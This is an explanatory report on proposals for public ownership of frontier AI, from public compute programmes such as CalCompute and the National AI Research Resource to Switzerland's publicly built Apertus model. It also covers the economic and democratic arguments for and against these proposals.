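# Public Ownership and Public Options for Frontier AI

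## What public ownership of frontier AI means and why it is proposed

Proposals for public ownership of frontier AI would have governments, or bodies acting for the public, own, run or hold shares in operations that a few private companies now control. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of building them. The main developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. China's developers are private or partly private firms that the state supervises closely. The proposals range from mild to drastic, from giving researchers time on public computing systems to transferring whole companies to the state.

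A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Banks of specialised chips process an enormous quantity of text, images and computer code, compare the model's prediction at each step with what actually comes next, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. Further training on worked tasks and graded answers enables the model to hold a conversation or write software. Answering each user's request also requires chips. The chips and the data centres around them are usually called compute.

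A government that wanted its own frontier model would find some of the ingredients easier to get than others. It can buy compute, given the money and some years to build. Much of the training text is on the open internet. The weights are a file, so anyone who obtains a copy, lawfully or by theft, can run the model on enough chips. Skilled people are harder to secure because they can resign. Even in China, where the state has far more power over firms, a takeover could backfire if the nationalized developer lost its best researchers, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* The developer could then fall behind however much state compute it had. Frontier models also "depreciate within months", according to *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier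 on Security. A state that took over an AI company would therefore mostly be taking on an obligation to keep spending.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put the 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI) at up to $828 billion, not far short of the roughly $1 trillion the United States spends on defence each year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic alone had operating expenses of $17.5 billion in that quarter and has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Public investment has so far been much smaller. According to Hajdari (2026), in *Public ownership of AI?*, Britain launched a fund in April 2026 to invest £500 million in British AI companies, which is less than a thousandth of what the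 five American companies plan to spend this year.

### Income, decisions and operation

The phrase "public ownership" conflates three things that different parties can hold. The first is the right to income, from dividends and gains in share value. The second is the right to make decisions, which includes voting for directors and, more important in this field, deciding whether, when and to whom a model is released. The third is day-to-day operation, which includes hiring staff, training models, securing the weights and running the data centres.

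Anthropic's share structure already separates income from control. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from its sale of shares in November 2026 (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026), but the buyers got very little say. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the classes of stock. The Class A shares on public sale earn income, but together they can never carry more than 49.9 percent of the vote. A single Class F share, which the seven co-founders hold jointly, carries the other 50.1 percent on almost every question and earns nothing. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which earn income and have almost no votes. A single Class T share lets a trust elect a majority of the board, and the trust is designed so that its trustees have no financial interest in the company (Anthropic, *The Long-Term Benefit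 Trust*). A government that bought every Class A share would gain if Anthropic prospered, but it would still lose almost any vote on which the founders agreed.

A state can also control a company's decisions without owning shares, by requiring a licence for release or using its influence as a customer. This is soft nationalization, in which state control grows while the company stays in private hands. The Cairo Review breaks "nationalization" down into custody of the models, authority over release, control of access and the final right to decide, and places formal seizure at the far end of a range that starts with reporting rules.

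| Proposal | Income from the companies | Decisions | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public compute | Private | Public only over who uses the public machines | Public for the computing centre |
| Public option: a public model that competes with private ones | Private | Public only over the public model | Public for that model |
| Public stake without votes | Shared | Private | Private |
| Public stake with votes | Shared | Shared | Private |
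| Soft nationalization | Private | Partly public, above all over release and access | Private |
| Nationalization | Public | Public | Public, or a contractor's |

Governments are already pursuing the options at the top of the table. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) covers nine governments, including those of Singapore, India and the United States, that are building or planning some kind of public AI infrastructure. At the bottom of the table, Schneier on Security argues that the United States should take over OpenAI and Anthropic and turn them into national labs under democratic control if the financial markets give up on them. International proposals fit the table less neatly. A "CERN for AI" would be a large research institution funded by several states, modeled on the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Some versions would compete with the companies, and others would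 absorb their work.

Full nationalization might also leave the state without some of the compute an AI company uses, because AI companies rent a good deal of it. Anthropic, for example, has a deal for computing resources with SpaceX, the parent of its rival xAI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A state that nationalized Anthropic would get the weights, the leases and whichever employees chose to stay, but not SpaceX's data centres.

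### The argument from risk

When Anthropic prepared to sell its shares, it warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words in the filing's risk section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Companies write such sections partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the length is weak evidence of danger. But if one of the worst warnings came true, most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares in the company. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and it is the starting point of the risk argument for public control.

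As a hypothetical example, a company worth $400 billion has a new model ready to release. Three more months of testing would cost $1 billion and cut the chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. The disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, so the test would save the world $100 billion on average. Lawsuits after a disaster could wipe out the company, but its shareholders would lose no more than the $400 billion it is worth, because they are not personally liable for its debts. The test would therefore save them only $4 billion on average. That is still more than $1 billion, so a company without competitors would run the test. It would refuse if the test cost $5 billion, or even $50 billion, although the benefit to the world would still be well above the cost.

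If a rival takes $8 billion of business while the company is testing, the test costs the shareholders $9 billion in all and saves them $4 billion, so they skip it. The $8 billion only moves from one company to the other, so it is no loss to the world. The rival skips its own test for the same reason. A rule that made both companies test would leave each better off, because neither would lose customers and each would spend $1 billion to save $4 billion. Theorists have built formal models of such races, but this arithmetic is enough to show the basic problem.

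Anthropic's conduct fits the pattern. In February 2026 the company replaced a firm commitment to pause with one that applies only if it leads the field and the risk of catastrophe is material, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME magazine that if Anthropic paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) also got the impression from the October share filing that the company will not slow down by itself and expects to lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to improve AI. This is good evidence that competitive pressure exists, but weaker evidence that safety spending is too low, since a company has a strong incentive to blame its competitors and nobody knows what the right amount would be.

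The arithmetic ignores that founders and shareholders would also die in an extinction, which gives them a motive for caution that share prices don't reflect. A more serious objection is that the example doesn't require public ownership, because a law making both companies run the test would solve the problem. Those who prefer ownership must also believe something else, perhaps that an outside regulator would learn too little too late, or that companies this rich would gradually weaken the rules.

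A public owner would also have to weigh the gains and losses from testing. If the state ran only one of the two companies, testing would still lose that company $8 billion worth of customers. If the state owned every domestic developer, it would still have foreign rivals. If a quarter of the damage fell within its borders, a government that counted only its own citizens would value the test at $25 billion, much more than the $4 billion it is worth to shareholders but much less than the $100 billion it is worth to the world. A treasury that held half the shares but no votes would profit from fast releases without being able to stop any of them.

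### The argument from distribution and democracy

The other argument for public ownership does not depend on AI being dangerous. AI companies trained their models on the writing of a vast number of people, most of whom they never asked or paid, and the models may change or replace the work of even more people. On this view, a handful of owners should not keep the gains or decide how the technology develops. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public take half the shares in the AI companies. He argues that the shares would return some of the wealth to the public, and that the votes attached to them would let the government "block decisions that hurt our citizens". Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), which quotes this passage, endorses both goals but rejects his means.

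Complaints about wealth and complaints about power are separate, and addressing one may not address the other. Lichtenberg noted that Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. The Class F share lets them do so and still keep the deciding vote.

Supporters often cite older industries as precedents. Hajdari noted that France nationalized gas, electricity and coal between 1944 and 1946, and that American railways came under federal regulation in 1887 after decades of anger at what they charged farmers. Neither precedent is a close match. France had to merge about 200 generating companies and 1,150 distributors, whereas a few companies already control frontier AI. The American railways were regulated but stayed private, so they are a better precedent for public authority over an essential technology than for public ownership of it.

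The two arguments have tended to attract different people. Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future, including from human extinction, is a key moral priority. To a longtermist, the $10 trillion in the example is far too low for the worst case, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. The company's share of the loss would then be close to zero. The left has argued for public ownership of railways, power and banks for well over a century. It can extend that case to AI without taking any view on extinction, and some on the left distrust the extinction warnings altogether.

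Public ownership appeals to people who hold both views because a single transfer of control seems to address both the danger of AI and its ownership by oligarchs. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with oligarchs while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at stake. But the two concerns can lead to different demands. Fear of catastrophe is a reason to want control over decisions about AI, and a share of the income would not reduce that danger. Payments to the public could, however, resolve much of the complaint about distribution. The two concerns can also conflict over timing, since people who want the benefits of AI widely shared may want them soon, while people who fear extinction mostly want more time.

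### Safer, slower, more accountable

Advocates of public control say it would make AI development safer, slower or more accountable, often without distinguishing the three. Each term needs a definition precise enough that a real case could fail to meet it.

Development is safer if models of a given capability are less likely to cause serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of a system. Nobody can observe the odds of a catastrophe that has not happened, so the evidence has to be indirect. It includes the number and severity of incidents, the share of staff and compute that goes to testing, and whether outsiders can examine a model before release. The strongest evidence is a release that somebody stopped or changed because of a bad test result.

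Slower development means that the most capable model anywhere reaches a given level later than it otherwise would have. A company that pauses while its rivals continue may slow only itself, which was Kaplan's point, and it may leave the lead to someone more careless. The measures to watch are the size of the largest training runs and the time between successive leading models. A public project that adds chips and researchers to the field probably speeds up development, however cautious its staff are.

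Accountability requires someone outside the developer who can find out in time what it is doing, demand reasons, and either overrule a decision or dismiss whoever made it. The public must also be able to remove that overseer. Anthropic's trust partly meets this standard, because the trustees can replace directors, but the public does not elect the trustees. A government department comes closer in principle, but it fails if its AI programme is so secret that legislators cannot learn what they are funding. A department that answers to voters is also not necessarily safer or slower, since voters may want the next model as soon as possible.

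## Public computing centres: CalCompute and the National AI Research Resource

The mildest proposal for public ownership leaves the AI companies alone and gives other people access to chips. Most AI work runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Marketplace (2025) reported that Meta, Microsoft and xAI have amassed hundreds of thousands or even millions of them. Only a handful of private companies can now afford to build and study the most advanced models. Academic researchers, who first explored many of the ideas behind those models, mostly cannot. A public computing centre buys GPUs with public money and lends time on them to researchers, small firms or public agencies. Supporters hope this will let people outside the companies check the companies' claims and build their own models.

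### California's CalCompute

California has a law about a public computing centre but has not built one. The plan for a public cluster, called CalCompute, first appeared in Senate Bill 1047 of 2024, which would mainly have imposed safety rules on the developers of large models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. An article in CalMatters (2025) argued that the CalCompute plan still deserved attention, and compared computing power to a highway system. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, revived the plan in Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mostly concerns disclosure by large developers, who must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, but a separate section covers CalCompute.

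That section creates a consortium of 14 unpaid members inside the state's Government Operations Agency to write a framework for a cluster, but it does not order anyone to build one. Under the statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, the agency's secretary appoints eight members, four from universities and national laboratories and four experts in technology. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three from labour organisations, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three ethicists, consumer advocates or similar. The governor appoints the secretary, so the governor's side picks a majority. The consortium dissolves once it has delivered its report, so it would not run any cluster built from its framework.

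The report is due on 1 January 2027 and must have seven parts:

- a survey of the public, private and non-profit computing platforms California already has
- the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, and where the money could come from
- who should govern and operate it
- rules for its use, including how to choose users and projects
- the state's technology workforce, and fair routes into it
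- any proposed deals with companies or other bodies outside government
- how CalCompute could give priority to existing public employees

The statute requires CalCompute to include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", with staff to run it and help its users. The consortium must make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the University of California, which could then accept private donations for it.

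None of this takes effect until the legislature funds it. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's vote, reports the agency's estimate of $2.5 million for the consortium's work. It gives no estimate for the cluster itself and lists only "unknown but potentially significant" costs to the university.

Even the $2.5 million does not seem to have arrived. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026), from April, includes a request for money to carry out SB 53, but only $360,000 and one post for the Department of Technology, which must review the law's definitions every year. In May the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the appropriation, was still inviting nominations for all 14 seats. The California State Assembly's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) lists the Government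 Operations Agency's new money, including $4 million a year for a programme of teaching grants, but nothing for CalCompute. Money elsewhere in the budget could also bring the section into force. But in August the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in its register of required reports, still showed a due date and no report. If the legislature has appropriated nothing, that deadline has no legal force, because the section that sets it is not in force.

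A non-profit group that is also called CalCompute, but is not a state body, has offered to write the report. It asked donors for about $13,700, roughly $3,700 for AI models to help with research and drafting and $10,000 for rented compute, and promised to deliver by the deadline. Legislators could read the result, but it would not be a plan negotiated by universities, unions and consumer advocates, which the statute was designed to produce.

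Public compute in California has also grown through CENIC AIR, a shared system that the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) runs with CENIC, the state's academic network. By March 2026 it had 1,044 GPUs at more than 20 campuses, according to SDSC (2026). The colleges buy and house the hardware, while SDSC and CENIC do the specialised work of operating it. The community colleges now want $21 million from the state for a more independent AI network, which they say would come at a "fraction of the cost of commercial solutions", according to The Santa Barbara Independent's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026). One of their advisers conceded that university-designed models are less intuitive and need more careful prompting.

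The same article put California State University's contracts with OpenAI, which run through 2029, at about $56 million. That is more than 20 times what the agency wanted for the CalCompute report, so a shortage of money does not fully explain the delay.

### The National AI Research Resource and its counterparts abroad

The federal version, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), is further along. Congress asked for a plan in a law that took effect at the start of 2021, and two years later a task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on the resource over six years. In January 2024, the National Science Foundation launched a much smaller pilot that relied heavily on donations. Nvidia pledged $30 million worth of computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits.

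The pilot is a portal through which researchers apply for time on computers that agencies, universities and companies already run. It has no fixed stock of chips, so its capacity depends on what these providers offer. Jamison (2026), in *National Science Foundation Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*, reported that the pilot had supported more than 800 projects and had over 25 private and non-profit partners. The operations centre, which the foundation announced in September 2026, is meant to turn parts of the pilot into permanent infrastructure. The San Diego centre will run the operations centre with its counterpart at the University of Texas at Austin.

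New York, Britain and the European Union have bought their own computing hardware. The budgets and chip counts below are those the projects' backers announced in 2024 and 2025.

| Programme | Owner | Budget | Chips | Users | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empire AI | Consortium of New York universities and research institutes | $400 million at launch, public and private | About 100 in the first machine | Researchers at member institutions | First machine running since 2024, larger ones planned |
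| AI Research Resource | British government, with universities as hosts | £225 million for Isambard-AI, the largest machine | 5,448 in Isambard-AI | Academics, public bodies, small firms | Isambard-AI fully open since July 2025 |
| AI Factories | EU and member states | About €10 billion for 2021–2027, including supercomputers | About 24,000 in JUPITER, the largest machine | Start-ups, small firms, researchers | 19 sites chosen by October 2025 |

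The EU's planned "gigafactories" would be several times larger than JUPITER.

### Sharing the machine, and a frontier training run

Researchers normally apply for time on a public machine in GPU-hours, each of which is the use of one chip for one hour. Reviewers judge the project's scientific merit and whether its software can use the chips efficiently. Approved projects receive a balance of hours. A scheduling program holds each job in a queue until enough chips are free, then deducts the hours the job uses. Many centres limit a single job to a day or two so that nobody can monopolise the machine. Longer jobs have to save their progress and rejoin the queue.

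A cluster of 5,000 chips, slightly smaller than Isambard-AI, can provide 43.8 million GPU-hours a year. If 800 projects shared them equally, each would get about 55,000 GPU-hours, or roughly six chips running all year.

A frontier training run needs far more. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Nvidia's H100, for several years the standard chip for AI training, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the usual precision. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40 percent of that speed.

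5,000 chips × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^18 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^18) = 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 579 days

So the run would take 19 months if no chip failed and all 800 projects gave up their computing time. Chips two and a half times as fast would cut that to under eight months. A company with 200,000 H100s could finish the run in about two weeks if it kept them equally busy.

These figures make the public cluster look more capable than it is. The 10^26 figure is a legal threshold from 2025, and a leading run in 2026 may be well above it. A run ten times as large would take the cluster almost 16 years. Companies also use a great deal of compute on experiments before the final run and on answering users afterwards. Since frontier models lose much of their value within months, a public model that took 19 months to train would probably be out of date by the time it was finished.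 CENIC AIR could not realistically attempt the run, because its chips sit on separate campuses and large-scale training needs very fast connections between chips.

### What researchers can do with public chips

A project can still do a lot of useful work with a share of 55,000 GPU-hours. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits in the memory of 16 H100s. The project's share would keep those 16 chips running for about 20 weeks. In that time a team could test whether the model gives dangerous advice, try to remove its safeguards, or study how it works internally.

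The same share would also train a small model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 8 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens would therefore need 4.8 × 10^22 operations, roughly one two-thousandth of SB 53's threshold. At the speed assumed above, this would take about 33,000 GPU-hours. Safety researchers can deliberately plant a flaw in a model of this size and test whether their methods find it. With a whole machine, a country can attempt more ambitious training, as Switzerland did with the model it trained on its public Alps supercomputer.

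Independent evaluation requires access to a model's weights as well as computing power. Researchers can download open models, but the leading American companies do not release the weights of their best ones. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but it does not give those evaluators a right to the weights. A university with thousands of public GPUs would still need a company's permission to look inside the models that most need checking.

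A public cluster gives the state no power over the companies either. Its managers could make safety tests a condition of using it, but a company with its own data centres would never have to accept that condition. The cluster would probably have little effect on the pace of AI development, and if anything would speed it up. The Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, and its allies told legislators that CalCompute would catalyse research and support smaller start-ups. The share of computing time that went to safety work would depend on whoever allocated it, and SB 53 leaves the consortium to recommend the allocation process.

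Some critics of corporate power oppose public compute because it sends public money to dominant technology companies. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research groups in New York, raised this objection to the federal plan in 2021. If the government rents its computing, it pays Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose dominance the programme is supposed to offset. If it buys its own machines, much of the money goes to Nvidia. Donated credits can also benefit the donor, since researchers who learn to work on its platform may stay there.

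CalCompute's statute partly addresses this. A platform that the public fully owns and hosts would not have to rent from a cloud company, and the consortium would have to describe in its report any proposed contract with a company. The state would still have to buy chips, but Isambard-AI cost about $300 million, less than 0.04 percent of what the five big American companies may spend on capital projects this year. Losing an order of that size would barely affect Nvidia, while researchers who lost the machine would have to rent from the cloud companies anyway or go without.

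## A publicly built model: Switzerland's Apertus and the AI public option

Under a public option, the government or a body it funds would build an AI model itself and offer it alongside private ones, rather than just lending chips to others as a public computing centre does. The name comes from the American health care debate, where it meant a government insurance plan that people could choose instead of a private one. Switzerland has come close to trying the idea. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre have built Apertus, a family of models that anyone can download, and advocates of a public option now cite it as their example.

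### The case for a public model

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed an American public option in *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (2023), which put the computing cost of training one competitive model at $100 million or more. They argued that subsidies for start-ups would not break the big companies' hold, because start-ups rent their computers from those companies and often sell themselves to them. A government could afford the training without owning chip factories or data centres.

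Schneier and Sanders considered two cheaper routes and rejected both. If the government bought licences from the companies, it would learn little about how they trained their models and would have no control over the training. If it relied on non-profit developers, they could change course without asking the public, as Schneier and Sanders think OpenAI did. The two writers accepted that a public model might be worse than private ones and slower to improve, but thought wider access justified this.

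By June 2026, according to Schneier on Security, they were describing the public model as a "competitive baseline" that private products would have to match or beat. They preferred it to public shareholdings, which they think would tie the government to the companies' profits. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because if the public model is much worse than the companies' products, the companies can beat the baseline without changing anything.

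A second version of the proposal starts from national security. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) propose that the American government own data centres, organise public data, train models and hire the staff to do so. They would also regulate the private industry like a utility. American law once barred railways from owning the coal companies whose coal they carried, because a railway that owned a mine could overcharge rival mines. Similar rules could separate chip makers, cloud providers and model developers, and require each to serve all customers on equal terms.

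Sitaraman and Pascal worry mainly about dependence. A government with a single supplier has to pay whatever the supplier charges, and the supplier's owner may refuse service over a political disagreement. They point to Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine. They also argue that companies spend too little on safety research because everyone shares the benefit, so the government should build its own frontier models to study. If a model with truly dangerous abilities ever appears, they would rather public employees encountered it first, in a closed and classified facility.

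Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) define public AI in *An Alternative to Regulation* as publicly accessible models that public bodies fund, provide and govern. They expect such models to set a floor for AI services, and they think officials who have built a model will regulate better than those who have not. In *White Paper on Public AI*, Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) recommend one state-of-the-art "capstone model" with smaller specialised models around it.

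### How a public model could put pressure on private ones

A public model does not have to win many customers to affect a market. Suppose a government agency can use a public translation service at a cost *c* per year. A private model is better, and the agency values the difference at *g*. Changing suppliers would cost it *s*, spread over the life of the contract. The most the private company can charge before the agency leaves is then:

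maximum price = *c* + *g* + *s*

If *c* is $10,000, *g* is $3,000 and *s* is $2,000, the ceiling is $15,000. A company that used to charge $25,000 has to cut its price by $10,000 or lose the contract. If it cuts the price, the public service saves the agency $10,000 even though the agency doesn't use it. But if the private model improves until the agency values the difference at $40,000, the ceiling rises to $52,000 and the public service no longer affects the price.

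So the public model has to be nearly as good as private ones at the agency's task, and switching to it has to be cheap. Funding also has to be steady, because an agency that expects the public service to close next year must budget for switching twice. On quality, Vincent and colleagues warned that public AI "has to be good, or at least competitive with private options".

The same reasoning applies to some of a company's conduct as well as its prices. If an agency may not send confidential files to an outside company, the private model loses some of its advantage over the public one and can become the worse choice, so the company has a reason to offer better privacy. This works because the customer cares about privacy, but a customer has much less reason to act on catastrophic risk. Most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on other people, so a buyer gains almost nothing by choosing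 the developer that tests for longer. Even if a public model were built with great care, rival developers would have little commercial reason to copy that care.

Government purchasing is a partial exception, since a government answers to the people who would be harmed. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that a public model would increase competition even if only the government could use it, because officials could threaten to do the work in-house. Officials could use that threat to ask for more testing as well as lower prices, but only from companies that want government contracts.

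### How Switzerland built Apertus

ETH Zurich, its sister institute EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano lead the project. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes how the team trained the first version on Alps, a public supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia chips, using a grant of computing time from CSCS. The team released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Both were trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40 percent of it not in English.

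The main training run for the larger model took about 6 million GPU-hours on up to 4,096 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, that comes to $15 million, excluding salaries, experiments and failed runs. At its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends that much in about two hours.

The training run used 6.74 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, roughly a fifteenth of the threshold for a frontier model under California's SB 53. The team estimated that it could repeat the training in about 90 days now that the system works properly. At that pace, a run at SB 53's threshold would take the same 4,096 chips more than three and a half years.

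Much of the work went into making the system run properly. A bug in Nvidia's driver software slowed some jobs unpredictably, a fault in the Linux operating system crashed machines, and slow storage delayed the data. Even after the fixes, the engineers planned for a failure every few hours, so the software saved its progress every 250 steps. CSCS also extended its time limit for jobs to 48 hours, and each job queued the next one.

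The team was unusually strict about data. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs to stay away. The team collected the opt-outs in force in January 2025 and applied them to older copies of the web too, so text was removed even if its publisher had opted out after it was copied. They also filtered out personal information and toxic content. To keep the model from reproducing its training text word for word, they used a method called the Goldfish objective, which skips some of the tokens in each passage when scoring the model's predictions, so the model is never trained to predict the full passage. In the team's tests, this suppressed verbatim recall even of texts that the model had been trained on 128 times.

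Rudi Belotti, an official in the canton of Ticino, has said that the training text came from sources "released for AI training". That is an overstatement, because website owners who haven't opted out have not given permission and may never have heard of robots.txt.

Apertus is fully open, meaning its builders publish the training data and methods along with the weights. Most models that companies describe as open come with only the weights.

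Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) trained the small model on about 4 trillion more tokens and the large one on about 2 trillion more. The new version accepts images and audio, can reason at length before it answers, and can take in 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before. It also follows instructions and uses outside software better.

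### Test results and users

The table gives some of the percentages that Xu and colleagues published for the larger Apertus model, with extended reasoning switched off. OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is also fully open. Meta, Google and Alibaba release only the weights of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 (70) | Apertus 1.5 (70) | OLMo 3.1 (32) | Llama 3.3 (70) | Gemma 4 (31) | Qwen3.5 (27) |
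|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 87.6 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 58.5 | 72.1 | 61.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 79.6 | 75.0 | 96.4 | 89.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 74.2 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

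Version 1.5 is a big improvement on its predecessor but still well behind. Apertus scores 32 percent on the science test, where random guessing among the four options would score 25. Gemma has fewer than half as many weights as Apertus but does better on questions about Switzerland. Full openness does not explain the whole gap, since OLMo is also fully open, is much smaller, and is ahead of Apertus in the first four rows. The 8-billion-weight version of Apertus compares better with models of its own size, and it follows instructions better than all of those in the comparison.

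Xu and colleagues did not test any closed models, but scores on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, allow a rough comparison. The larger Apertus model got 21.7 percent with reasoning switched on. OpenAI had reported about 95 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025, before the first Apertus came out. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype*, reports that an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products on Apertus, thought the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch.

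Within weeks of the launch, some users were calling Apertus "unusable". Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's user community, told Ibrahim that the model was meant as a foundation for others to adapt, never as a rival to ChatGPT. By September 2026 people had downloaded it more than four million times, and Lavrovsky knew of at least 70 outside deployments. AI Singapore has adapted it for Southeast Asian languages, and a newsroom in Basel uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. Four million downloads is respectable for a university project, but Meta's Llama 3.1-8B was getting about six million a month in May 2025, according to *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025).

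The best-documented public user is the canton of Ticino, which needs to translate sensitive documents between Italian, German, French, Romanian, Ukrainian and other languages. Staff could use online translators such as DeepL but had to remove confidential details by hand where necessary. Artificialy built the canton a translation tool on the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, which runs in the canton's own data centre. According to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* (2026), about 100 employees were to test it first.

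In Artificialy's own translation tests, the small Apertus model scored 90 percent, the large one 92 and Meta's Llama Scout 91.4. After further training on translations, the small Apertus model reached 94. This is weak evidence that Apertus is the better translator, because Artificialy sells the tool and EPFL reports no score for a Llama model with the same extra training. The results do show that a small public model can be good enough for an office where confidentiality matters a lot.

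Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, came to a different conclusion after testing Apertus in a tool that answers residents' questions about the city. Version 1.5 gave more useful answers and more often indicated when it lacked information, but it lagged on Liip's most important criterion, whether the sources support every part of an answer. Liip has not used Apertus in any client project.

There is no sign so far that Apertus has led any developer to cut prices, publish its training data or otherwise change its conduct. The closest case is in Ticino, where Apertus replaced Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral. Mixtral's weights were already free to download, so Mistral may not have lost any money. More generally, a public model that is weaker than existing free ones is unlikely to push prices down further. Anyone who wants a cheap alternative to OpenAI can already download Gemma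 or Qwen, which do better than Apertus on most tests.

Apertus is an imperfect test of the theory because its builders are not trying to do what Schneier and Sanders want. When CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5, Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Apertus is more like insurance. Meta can stop publishing its models or tighten the licence whenever it likes, as Tan and colleagues point out, but the Swiss have published enough for someone else to carry on the work.

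### Cost, suppliers and upkeep

Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure and used to be a contractor in government supercomputing, went through the Vanderbilt paper line by line in *A critique of the call for public AI* and found very little to like. Sitaraman and Pascal had suggested that public AI could work on neglected problems such as poverty and disease. Lockwood replied that such applications are the cheap part and most of the money would go on duplicating the companies' data centres, operations and model training. Lockwood calls building frontier models in parallel so that the government can inspect them "not tractable, full stop". Sitaraman and Pascal say their project would complement private industry, but Lockwood sees little difference between that and competing with it badly.

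Sitaraman and Pascal anticipated the complaint about cost and cited the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the internet. Lockwood thinks those precedents don't apply to AI, because the American government has led in fields where nobody could make a profit, and companies can profit from AI. Lockwood also asks what would happen to a public data centre full of costly chips when Congress fails to pass a budget, and thinks hiring would be an even harder problem.

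Apertus supports part of each side's case. Lockwood wanted to see one of the world's ten largest supercomputers, in a government lab, train a trillion-weight model to completion. The Swiss used Alps, which was in the top ten, and finished training a model one-fourteenth that size after considerable trouble with the machine. A government can evidently afford to build a useful model. Lockwood is probably right about the frontier, where one training run would be many times larger and the model would need replacing within months.

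Lockwood also thinks the public sector could never work without private partners. Contractors run American national laboratories such as Oak Ridge, and companies like IBM and HPE build their computers. Apertus also depended on private companies. HPE built Alps, Nvidia made the chips and wrote the software on which the Swiss based their training code, and users download the model from the company Hugging Face. The builders used two OpenAI models to grade some of their tests.

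Sitaraman and Pascal see this kind of reliance as a defect, and complain that the federal pilot for lending out compute is not truly public because companies supply much of the hardware. But buying a machine is less risky than renting a service. Nvidia could refuse to sell Switzerland its next supercomputer, but it could not take back the weights of a model already trained on Alps. Sieker and colleagues accept the dependence and advise governments to coordinate public and private suppliers rather than try to own every layer.

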